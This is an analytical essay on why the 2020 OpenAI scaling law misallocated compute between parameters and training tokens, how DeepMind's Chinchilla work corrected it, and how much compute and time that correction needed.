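OpenAI applied the law most directly. In the GPT-3 report, Brown and colleagues cited the 2020 analysis as their reason for training much larger models on far fewer tokens than was usual. But they trained all eight sizes of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on the same 300 billion tokens. The law doesn't support that choice, because it prescribes a different amount of text for each compute budget.

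Later developers copied the figure of roughly 300 billion training tokens, which Hoffmann and colleagues trace to the 2020 law and to GPT-3's training setup. DeepMind trained all six models in the Gopher family on 300 billion tokens. The Gopher paper, *Scaling Language Models*, states the figure without deriving it from a compute budget. It cites the 2020 paper for the relation between loss and model size, and presents GPT-3 as proof that the predicted gains were real.

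The next table compares the five models with the sizes the two laws give for the same compute. The ranges for the 2020 law come from counting either half or all of the budget as C_min. All figures are in billions.

| Model | Parameters as trained | Parameters under the 2020 law | Tokens under the 2020 law | Parameters at 20 tokens each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 | 310–520 | 100–170 | 51 |
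| Jurassic-1 | 178 | 320–520 | 100–170 | 52 |
| Gopher | 280 | 480–800 | 120–200 | 69 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 | 650–1,080 | 130–220 | 85 |
| LaMDA | 137 | 170–280 | 80–130 | 34 |

Every model, including Gopher and even Megatron-Turing NLG, was smaller than the 2020 formula implied and was trained on more text.

When scaling up, however, developers favored model size over text even more than the formula prescribed. Megatron-Turing NLG used about 2.7 times as much compute as GPT-3. Under the 2020 exponents, that increase would have gone into a model 2.1 times as large, trained on 1.3 times as much text. Microsoft and Nvidia instead tripled the model's size and used 10 percent less text. Keeping the token count fixed corresponds to an allocation exponent of 1, since all the extra compute goes into parameters. Nvidia's estimates for a future trillion-parameter model assumed 450 billion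 tokens, less than half a token per parameter.

The developers thus followed the direction of the advice in OpenAI's paper but took the amount of training text from GPT-3. Using GPT-3's amount protected them from part of the paper's error. Under Epoch AI's refit of DeepMind's formula, a model that followed the 2020 equation exactly at Gopher's budget would have had a loss 0.01 to 0.04 nats higher than Gopher's. For comparison, Chinchilla's division of compute between model size and text lowered the predicted loss by 0.026 nats.

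### Why these models could not expose the error

Testing whether GPT-3 or Gopher was too large required training a second model with the same compute, fewer parameters and more text. No developer in the table published such a pair before Chinchilla. According to Gopher's model card, DeepMind could not train it more than once because of the cost.

The smaller models in each family did not fill the gap, because they all trained on the same amount of text. In DeepMind's three-term formula, fixing the amount of text, D, makes the data term a constant. The loss falls smoothly as model size, N, grows, and the curve looks the same whether extra text would lower the loss a lot or hardly at all. A researcher can't separate that constant from the irreducible loss E or estimate β, which the allocation exponent depends on.

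Models in the Gopher family ranged from about 6,800 training tokens per parameter for the smallest, with 44 million parameters, to 1.1 for Gopher itself. The second-largest, with 7.1 billion parameters, had 42 tokens per parameter, which happened to be fairly close to the ratio DeepMind later recommended. But it used about a fiftieth of Gopher's compute, and DeepMind trained no model between the two sizes. Both laws predicted a lower loss for Gopher, so comparing the two models could not show which law was right.

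Comparisons between laboratories were not much more informative. In the scores that Hoffmann and colleagues collected, Megatron-Turing NLG beat GPT-3 by only 0.4 to 2.8 percentage points on five tests of reading and common sense, but by 18 on a sixth, BoolQ. Epoch AI's refit also predicts a small improvement, about 0.014 nats for 2.7 times the compute. A reader might have found the gains disappointing for a model three times the size, but had no reason to attribute them to a shortage of text, because the two models also differed in training text and, on some tests, in the format of the questions.

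### From Gopher to Chinchilla

Most of the people who corrected the law had worked on Gopher. The Chinchilla paper has 22 authors, and 20 of them also co-wrote the Gopher paper, *Scaling Language Models*, which thanks the other two in its acknowledgements for helping to keep experiments running. Two of the Chinchilla paper's four lead authors, Jordan Hoffmann and Sebastian Borgeaud, were among the six people credited with designing Gopher and its training strategy.

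After training Gopher, DeepMind looked for ways to reduce the compute such models need. It tried removing parameters during training, training networks with most connections switched off, and using a small model to teach a larger one. The best result came from copying the layers of a trained model with 4.5 billion parameters to build one with 9 billion. The larger model needed 40 percent less compute to match a model of the same size trained from scratch. Hoffmann and Laurent Sifre, another Chinchilla lead author, worked on copying layers and on using small models to teach larger ones.

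In all this work, the standard length of a full run was 300 billion tokens, and an appendix on the layer-copying experiments calls such a run training "to convergence". If a model has converged, there is little reason to train it on more text. *Scaling Language Models* accordingly describes two ways to continue: spend more energy and compute on larger models, or find more efficient architectures. For future work on efficient training, it lists architecture search, lower numerical precision and models that look up text, among other ideas, but not a different split between parameters and tokens.

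By the end of 2020, DeepMind already had enough text to train Chinchilla. Its MassiveText collection held about 2.35 trillion tokens, of which Gopher used 12.8 percent. The team gathered the collection's web pages and code in November 2020, the month Gopher's training began. DeepMind later trained Chinchilla on the same collection, repeating some text only from its main web portion and Wikipedia.

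Two other projects led the researchers toward the question of how much text a model needs. One was RETRO, a model that searches a large text collection for relevant passages while it makes predictions. DeepMind published it in December 2021, and its author list begins with three of Chinchilla's four lead authors and ends with the fourth. RETRO had only 7 billion parameters but matched GPT-3 at predicting text. Hoffmann and colleagues write that such retrieval effectively increases the number of tokens a model sees in training, by a factor of about ten in RETRO's case. They took this as a sign that performance might depend more on the amount of data than researchers had thought.

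The other project directly challenged the 2020 equations. In February 2022, Clark, de las Casas and colleagues published *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, a study of networks in which some layers have several versions, called experts, and each token goes through only one of them. Of Chinchilla's 22 authors, 19 contributed to the paper.

### The challenge in an appendix

In their main experiment, Clark and colleagues trained 168 models of six sizes, with up to 512 experts per routed layer. Every model trained for 250,000 updates, or about 130 billion tokens, as long as OpenAI's default run in 2020. For the models without experts, the team measured an exponent of 0.078 for loss against model size, compared with OpenAI's 0.076, and called the agreement "a reassuring sanity check".

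An appendix gives less reassuring results. The team trained additional models with 15 million parameters for 75,000 and 1,000,000 updates, matching the learning-rate decay to each length. Even the version without experts had not converged after 130 billion tokens, or nearly 9,000 per parameter. Training it on four times as much text lowered the loss by 0.05 nats, whereas OpenAI's equation for the length of training, with its batch-size correction, predicts a drop of about 0.03. The difference is small, and the two teams used different text, but it suggests that OpenAI's equation underestimated the benefit of longer training.

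Clark and colleagues concluded that convergence was the wrong standard for large text datasets, and that researchers should compare models at a stated number of tokens. Their results also depended on the learning-rate schedule. After the same number of tokens, the benefit of adding experts differed greatly between the short, medium and long runs because each was at a different point in its schedule.

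They then turned to L(N, S), the equation from which Kaplan and colleagues had derived the allocation rule, and gave two reasons why it did not describe their models. One was their argument that, on logarithmic axes, the equation implies the same slope of loss against model size throughout training, whereas their measured slope changed steadily. But a changing slope is not by itself evidence against the equation. The equation adds a size term and a training term, so the slope depends on the size term's share of the total loss. With OpenAI's constants and 100 million parameters, the slope would steepen from 0.069 after 10,000 large-batch updates to 0.076 after 100,000.

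Their other, more direct reason was that they could not fit the equation well to their training curves. They did not claim to have disproved it, since the two teams' training setups differed. But they pointed out that without the equation they could no longer rely on OpenAI's fixed relation between the loss of a compute-efficient run and the loss at convergence. The advice to stop training about 10 percent above the final loss comes from that relation.

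DeepMind researchers had publicly questioned the basis of the 2020 rule nearly two months before they published a replacement. The team could not derive a new rule from the extra runs in the appendix because they had varied the length of training for only one model size. Part of the Chinchilla design resembled these runs but covered many model sizes. In the Chinchilla paper, Hoffmann and colleagues criticized the routing study, which most of them had helped to write, for using a fixed number of tokens, as OpenAI had.

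The appendix also contains a likely reason why DeepMind attributed the error to the learning-rate schedule. The team had just seen its own scaling coefficients change with the schedule, so it had reason to suspect the schedule when its allocation exponent disagreed with OpenAI's. Porian and colleagues later found that careful learning-rate decay was not essential to obtaining the 2022 law.

The documents give the order of publication but not the order of discovery. If the large sweep began after Gopher, the sweep, Chinchilla's training and the writing of the paper all took place in the 15 months between the end of Gopher's training and 29 March 2022. The papers do not show when in that period DeepMind began to doubt the 2020 law. The RETRO and routing projects plausibly led towards that doubt, but this is an inference from shared authors and closely related experiments.

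### What participants have said

There are few first-hand accounts. The most direct is DeepMind's April 2022 summary of the Chinchilla paper, in which Hoffmann and colleagues wrote that language modelling had concentrated on increasing the number of parameters, and added, "We also pursued this line of research at DeepMind." They did not explain there what changed their minds. Borgeaud returned to the subject in a December 2025 interview, and the Swedish podcast directory Brapodd lists one of its chapters as covering the path from Gopher to Chinchilla and RETRO.

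On OpenAI's side, the later views of Kaplan, McCandlish and Dario Amodei about the error are poorly documented. Kaplan has continued to defend extrapolation in general. In a June 2025 talk quoted in Buteau's *lessons from jared kaplan*, he argued that a trend that holds over many orders of magnitude will probably continue for a long time. The loss trends support this argument, unlike the 2020 allocation rule. Kaplan's remark is not about the 2020 error and does not explain what OpenAI's researchers thought at the time.

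It is unclear whether another laboratory privately knew the right exponent before March 2022. The models that companies trained provide indirect evidence. Microsoft and Nvidia used more compute than Gopher's training took on a model with half a token per parameter. They would have had little reason to do so if they had known how much better a smaller model could be. OpenAI presented no larger language model between GPT-3 and the Chinchilla paper, so its published models provide no similar evidence.

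### Explanations for the delay

Participants' accounts give the clearest support to cost as the explanation. Gopher's developers said they could not afford to repeat the run, and Hoffmann and colleagues wrote that it is typically feasible to train such models only once. Cost explains why nobody had a full-scale comparison, but not why smaller experiments didn't vary the amount of training text. At DeepMind, at least, the choice of experiment was also part of the problem. The routing study had 168 models, enough for a substantial survey of model size and text, but its designers varied model size and the number of experts instead.

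The success of the law for model size probably made that choice seem safe. GPT-3 performed well, Gopher improved on the best earlier language models in about 81 percent of the tasks with comparable results, and the routing study reproduced OpenAI's exponent almost exactly. All of these results were possible even with a badly wrong allocation rule, because each team had kept the amount of text fixed. It is an inference that the results reduced researchers' doubts, but the remark about a "sanity check" supports it by showing that the routing team took the agreement as reassurance about their own measurements.

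Participants' accounts, as well as the models themselves, show that developers were drawn to large parameter counts. Hoffmann and colleagues described a "race to train larger and larger models". They had found a better rule and so had a reason to emphasize the contrast, but other research from the time supports their description. Even teams trying to save compute often looked for ways to add parameters with little extra computation. Google's Switch Transformer had 1.7 trillion parameters but used only some of them for each token. Developers also had good reason beyond publicity to prefer larger models, which had been setting records.

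Publication delays kept information from other laboratories, but their effect on the correction is less clear. If DeepMind had described Gopher in early 2021, its rivals would have seen another record-setting model trained on 300 billion tokens, which would probably have strengthened the habit of training on about that many. Releasing the Chinchilla sweep earlier would have been far more useful, but its completion date is unknown, so the delay before publication could have been anything from a few weeks to most of a year.

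## How much compute the correction needed

Cost explains why nobody trained a second model with Gopher's compute before Chinchilla, but the allocation exponent came from much smaller runs. The largest experiment relevant to the correction used 18 million times as much compute as the smallest, which would take a few minutes on a single chip.

### What DeepMind's sweep cost

Chinchilla had the same budget as Gopher, 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP. Hoffmann and colleagues gave no total for the 400 or more smaller runs behind it, but a rough estimate takes three steps:

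1. The nine IsoFLOP budgets run from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP. If they are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, each is 2.2 times the one before, and training one model at every budget takes 5.5 × 10^21 FLOP.
2. Assume ten models per budget, enough to show a clear minimum. The IsoFLOP runs then cost 5.5 × 10^22 FLOP. With seven models per budget the figure is 3.9 × 10^22, and with fifteen it is 8.3 × 10^22.
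3. Add the runs that trained each model size for four different lengths. Their budgets are unknown. If all 400 runs were spread evenly over the nine budgets, the whole sweep would have cost 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

The sweep therefore probably took between a tenth and two fifths as much compute as Chinchilla. Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogues 36 innovations that went into Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3, and estimates the compute behind each from the published experiments. Its figure for the Chinchilla scaling laws, 1.05 × 10^23 FLOP, falls within that range and must exclude Chinchilla itself. No earlier innovation in the catalogue used as much.

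The largest budget accounted for more than half of the compute used in the IsoFLOP runs, and the largest two for nearly four fifths. A team that ran only the seven smaller budgets would have used about a fifth of the compute and still covered a hundredfold range of budgets.

### Porian's experiments in GPU-days

Porian and colleagues reported using 1.54 × 10^20 FLOP to measure the exponent once with a learning rate that stayed constant after warm-up. Matching the learning-rate decay to each run raised this to 2.99 × 10^20 FLOP, because each model then needed a separate run for every compute budget, whereas one run at a constant rate covers all the budgets.

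The search for good batch sizes and learning rates took another 2.04 × 10^20 FLOP. Porian and colleagues worked out afterwards that they could have found similar settings with 1.44 × 10^19 FLOP by using models of up to 57 million parameters and a simple rule for choosing β2.

The next table converts these figures into time on an A100, the data-centre GPU that Nvidia released in May 2020. The conversion uses an assumed 30 percent of the GPU's peak speed, which is 312 × 10^12 operations per second. The total for Porian's team is an estimate that covers the setups it trained on both datasets, the tuning and the extra checks.

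| Work | FLOP | Time on one A100 | How many times more Chinchilla used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearce and Song, five small models | 3.2 × 10^16 | 6 minutes | 18 million |
| Porian, tuning with hindsight | 1.44 × 10^19 | 2 days | 40,000 |
| Porian, one measurement, constant rate | 1.54 × 10^20 | 19 days | 3,700 |
| Porian, tuning as carried out | 2.04 × 10^20 | 25 days | 2,800 |
| Porian, one measurement, matched decay | 2.99 × 10^20 | 37 days | 1,900 |
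| Porian, everything | about 2 × 10^21 | 250 days | 290 |
| DeepMind, two-model test at 10^21 FLOP | 2 × 10^21 | 250 days | 290 |
| DeepMind, sweep (Barnett's estimate) | 1.05 × 10^23 | 36 years | 5.5 |
| Chinchilla | 5.76 × 10^23 | 195 years | 1 |

A machine with eight A100s could have completed the constant-rate measurement in two and a half days. On the older V100, which peaks at 125 × 10^12 operations per second, the measurement would have taken 48 GPU-days, or about seven weeks for Komatsuzaki, who had a single V100 in 2019. Small models often leave much of a chip idle, so the real times could easily be two or three times longer.

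The correction needed very little compute by OpenAI's standards. The company's default training run for a 1.5-billion-parameter model took about 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, eight times as much as the constant-rate measurement and more than three times as much as the measurement and tuning together.

The figure for Pearce and Song covers only the five runs they kept. They trained the three smallest models on 262 million tokens each and the two largest on 524 million. They tried four learning rates per model, so the total was about 1.3 × 10^17 FLOP, which is still less than an hour at the assumed speed. Models this small are not a sound basis for allocating a large budget, but they were enough to show that the exponent depends on which parameters are counted.

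### Replication for about a hundred dollars

By 2026 the measurement had become a routine part of a hobby-scale project. In January 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, trained a series of models at fixed compute budgets using nanochat, his compact codebase for training a small chatbot from scratch. He found exponents of about 0.5 for both parameters and tokens, and a best ratio of 8 tokens per parameter instead of Chinchilla's 20, Blockchain News reported. The cost was about $100 for roughly four hours on eight H100s, Nvidia's successor to the A100, according to a second Blockchain News report.

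Wang (2026), who reviewed the code two months later, describes a grid of four budgets and six model depths and gives the best ratio as about 10.5. As in earlier scaling studies, the ratio depends on which parameters are counted. About 55 percent of nanochat's parameters are in lookup tables that add information to the attention layers and require no arithmetic. Including or excluding them changes the number of tokens per parameter by a factor of 2.2, so neither 8 nor 10.5 is strong evidence about whether 20 was right for Chinchilla.

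A nanochat run logged on the documentation host Mintlify performed 4.33 × 10^19 FLOP in 3.04 hours on eight H100s, or about 5 × 10^14 FLOP per second on each chip. At that speed, the constant-rate measurement would take 11 hours on the same machine and cost $260 at the current price of about $24 an hour for eight chips. At the same speed and price, Chinchilla's run would cost about $1 million.

Training a model with GPT-2's abilities cost about $43,000 in 2019 and $48 in 2026, according to *nanochat*'s GitHub page. If the cost of measuring the exponent fell by the same factor of 900, the measurement would have cost around $230,000 in 2019. That is beyond the budgets of most university researchers but well within the budget of a company about to train GPT-3. This estimate is probably too high, because part of the fall comes from better training methods rather than cheaper computation.

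Karpathy also started with settings that other researchers had spent years improving. His result shows how little computation the measurement needs once somebody knows how to do it, not what it would have taken to find out in 2020.

### The compute saved at each scale

How much the correction was worth depends on the budget. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, expressed its value as a compute-equivalent gain, meaning the factor by which a better method reduces the compute needed for the same loss. For the change from the 2020 law to the 2022 law, they calculated it as follows:

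1. For a budget C, find the model size that the 2020 law recommends, N = 3.6 × 10^−6 × C^0.73, and the matching amount of text, C/(6N).
2. Put both into DeepMind's three-term formula, which they take as the truth, to get the loss.
3. Find the smallest budget that reaches the same loss when model and text are in the best proportion.
4. Divide C by that smaller budget.

The gain is 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they use as a typical budget for notable models in 2023. The table shows the results of their method at other budgets, first with DeepMind's published constants and then with Epoch AI's refitted ones. The last column gives the difference in loss between the two recommendations at equal compute, calculated with the refitted constants.

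| Budget (FLOP) | Gain, DeepMind's constants | Gain, refitted constants | Difference in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.00 |
| 10^20 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.01 |
| 10^21 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 0.03 |
| 10^22 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 0.05 |
| 10^23 | 7.3 | 3.9 | 0.06 |
| 5.76 × 10^23 | 14 | 6.5 | 0.06 |

At 10^19 FLOP both laws predict an optimal model size of about 265 million parameters, so switching laws gains nothing. Above that budget the predicted sizes diverge, but the loss hardly changes near the best size, and the excess loss grows roughly with the square of the distance from that size on a logarithmic scale. At 10^20 FLOP the 2020 law's model is 1.7 times too large, which raises the reducible part of the loss by less than 2 percent. At 10^21 it is 2.8 times too large and the increase is nearly 7 percent. At Gopher's budget it is 11 times too large.

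The difference at 10^20 FLOP is smaller than the 0.02 nats by which OpenAI's repeated runs varied. A team that trained one model by each rule at that scale could easily have got a lower loss from the worse rule. Gundlach and colleagues conclude from such cases that a method whose benefit grows with compute may look modest in small tests, so researchers may not recognise its value until they have committed a large budget.

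The gains in the table overstate what developers lost, because none of them followed the 2020 law exactly. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know which recipe many developers used. DeepMind's formula implies that a model with a good balance of parameters and training data could have matched Gopher's predicted loss with 3.6 times less compute. The refit lowers that figure to 2.4.

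Even the larger figures are small compared with the gain from replacing LSTMs with Transformers, the other change the paper examines. Of an estimated 3,360-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, the paper attributes a factor of 352 to that replacement, 3.7 to the new allocation, and the rest to improvements that help equally at every scale. The 352 depends on a long extrapolation from models with fewer than 30 million parameters, whose final runs took three days on eight V100s.

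### The case that analysis was the limit

The exponent can be measured at small scale even though the better rule brings little benefit there. Near 10^19 FLOP, the models that the two rules recommend perform too similarly for a direct comparison to show which rule is better. An IsoFLOP sweep measures the exponent by finding the best model size at each of several compute budgets and tracking how fast that size grows. The best size can change by a factor of ten across the sweep even if neither rule has a visible advantage at any single budget.

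Porian's team recovered the exponent of the 2022 law using budgets of up to 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP, where switching from the 2020 law to the 2022 law would have saved almost no compute. Including all the tuning, one such measurement took 3.6 × 10^20 FLOP. DeepMind's sweep used about 290 times as much. Part of that extra compute substituted for careful experimental design, because larger runs reduced the effect of flaws that a team working with small runs would have had to find.

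The usual objection is that Porian and colleagues knew in advance which exponent they were looking for. A team in 2020 would have made more wrong turns without that target, but it would have had enough compute for many of them. Ten times the compute of all Porian's published experiments is about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, a sixteenth of GPT-3's training run. However, the team would have had no reason to keep looking once its fits came out as straight lines.

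Porian and colleagues suggest that a predictable loss curve is a sign of well-chosen settings, and one that can be checked without already knowing the correct scaling law. They fitted a power law with an irreducible loss term to the lowest loss at each compute budget. The curve predicted losses at larger budgets well with tuned settings, but badly with each of the earlier setups. They then trained a 901-million-parameter model with 8 × 10^19 FLOP, three times their largest earlier budget, and its loss of 2.943 nats fell on the predicted trend.

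This clue probably would not have alerted OpenAI. Kaplan and colleagues had a nearly perfect power law for the loss, because two of their errors offset each other, and they had no estimate of the irreducible loss for language. To apply the test, they would have had to distrust a curve that already looked excellent.

### The case that large runs were the limit

Tuning mistakes also do the most damage in small runs. Shortening the warm-up and tuning the optimizer each changed the loss by up to 0.5 nats at Porian's lowest budgets, while the losses under the two rules differ by only 0.06 nats at Gopher's budget. A developer deciding how to spend millions of dollars in 2020 had good reason to distrust a result that depended so heavily on settings nobody yet knew how to choose. Porian's estimate also became steadily more precise as the team included larger budgets.

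Larger experiments also shorten the extrapolation. Going from Porian's largest budget to Chinchilla's multiplies compute by about 23,000, so an error of 0.03 in the exponent changes the recommended size by 35 percent. From DeepMind's largest budget to Gopher's, the factor is only 192, and the same error changes the size by 17 percent. But neither error would have led anyone to train a 280-billion-parameter model, and the loss is so flat near its minimum that a 35 percent error in size barely raises it.

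A stronger argument is that small models could not show whether a lower loss made a model more useful. Porian and colleagues point out that most of the abilities large models show without further training do not appear at the scale of their experiments. In 2020, researchers could still believe that parameter count mattered for reasoning in a way that the loss did not capture. Chinchilla's higher scores than Gopher's on exams and reading tests countered that belief.

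Two earlier results that took little compute did not visibly change how anyone trained a large model. Komatsuzaki recommended equal growth in 2019 on the basis of small runs, and Finnveden derived a lower exponent from OpenAI's own equations in 2020. But nobody offered developers a careful small-scale measurement of 0.50 before 2022, so we can't conclude that they would have ignored one.

DeepMind ran a smaller test with two models trained on 10^21 FLOP each. Together they took about a third of one percent of Chinchilla's compute, but the expected difference between them at that scale was too small to convince a sceptic.

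### Compute as a limit on AI research

Two studies of whether computing power limits AI research use the Chinchilla laws as an example, and they lean toward opposite conclusions. In one, Barnett found that researchers could still have developed about half of his 36 innovations under a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2. He concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. That cap would have blocked the Chinchilla laws, which took 1.05 × 10^23 FLOP.

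Porian's replication suggests that this entry makes the correction look more dependent on compute than it was. Under a cap of 10^21 FLOP a month, an example Barnett gives, DeepMind's sweep would have taken almost nine years, while Porian's measurement and tuning would have finished within two weeks. Barnett treats his figures as lower bounds on the compute researchers used, not on the compute they needed, and expects that scarcity would push them towards smaller experiments. He also warns that proving an innovation at scale often takes much more compute than the initial research, as it did for Chinchilla.

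Gundlach and colleagues emphasise that if the most valuable improvements pay off only at large scale, limits on compute prevent researchers from discovering them as well as from using them. The claim about discovery is weaker for the allocation rule, because a developer restricted to 10^19 FLOP could have discovered the correction but would have gained nothing from it.

This argument matters more now because training progress has sped up. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November, gives OpenAI's record of how well its base models predict a fixed set of text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, found that across 13 of these models, loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the newer pace, 26 months would bring as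 much improvement as 15 years at the older one. The fast period has lasted less than a year, so nobody knows whether it will continue.

The curve does not show how much of the change came from better ideas and how much from more machines. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used compute that was already available. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commentator from METR who thinks that gains in compute efficiency explain a very large part of the acceleration in AI research. These views can both be true, because a better method often shows its full value only in the next large run.

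Jared Kaplan, the lead author of the 2020 law and now Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December with his company's loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But a falling loss curve is poor evidence that a laboratory divides its compute well, since OpenAI's losses also fell smoothly in 2020, before the Chinchilla correction.

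### How much of the 26 months was avoidable

Noticing that the 2020 law might be wrong took almost no compute. OpenAI's paper contained equations that contradicted each other and a graph in which many of the best small runs ended before the warm-up did. A careful reader could have raised both points within weeks of publication.

Estimating the exponent needed perhaps 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP, depending on how many failed attempts a team made. At the assumed speed, 100 A100s could do even 10^22 FLOP in 12 days. The team would have needed much longer to design the runs, discover that settings such as β2 mattered, and convince themselves that a neat line was misleading. A reasonable guess is that noticing the error and estimating the exponent would together have taken five to seven months from January 2020, assuming the team had already decided the question was worth asking.

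Proving the result at full scale took the most machine time. Chinchilla's training run would have taken about 71 days on 1,000 A100s, and Gopher's had taken 38 days on DeepMind's own chips. Preparation, testing and writing would probably have added two or three months. DeepMind's whole sweep would have taken only 13 days on the same 1,000 A100s.

The time that faster thinking could have saved therefore depends mainly on how much proof developers would have demanded. The dates below apply if a team had its estimate by the summer of 2020.

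| Proof demanded | Likely publication | Months saved |
|---|---|---|
| Small runs alone | July to September 2020 | 18 to 20 |
| The next large model, trained by the new rule | January to March 2021 | 12 to 14 |
| Two large models with equal compute | April to June 2021 | 9 to 11 |

In the middle case, DeepMind would have used the same compute in November 2020 to train a model of Chinchilla's proportions instead of Gopher. It had already collected enough text. It would have had no second model trained with the same compute for comparison, but it could have checked the loss against the prediction from small runs and roughly compared the model's scores with those published for GPT-3. In the last case, DeepMind would have trained a second model immediately after Gopher, which would have doubled the already large amount of compute needed.

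Better analysis could have saved between 9 and 20 of the 26 months, most plausibly 12 to 14. Waiting for a large run to finish accounts for perhaps one to three months. The least certain part of this estimate is how long a team would have needed to find flaws it didn't know existed. If that had taken a year and a half instead of half a year, the middle case would have saved two months at most, but the lost time would still have been spent on thinking rather than waiting for machines.
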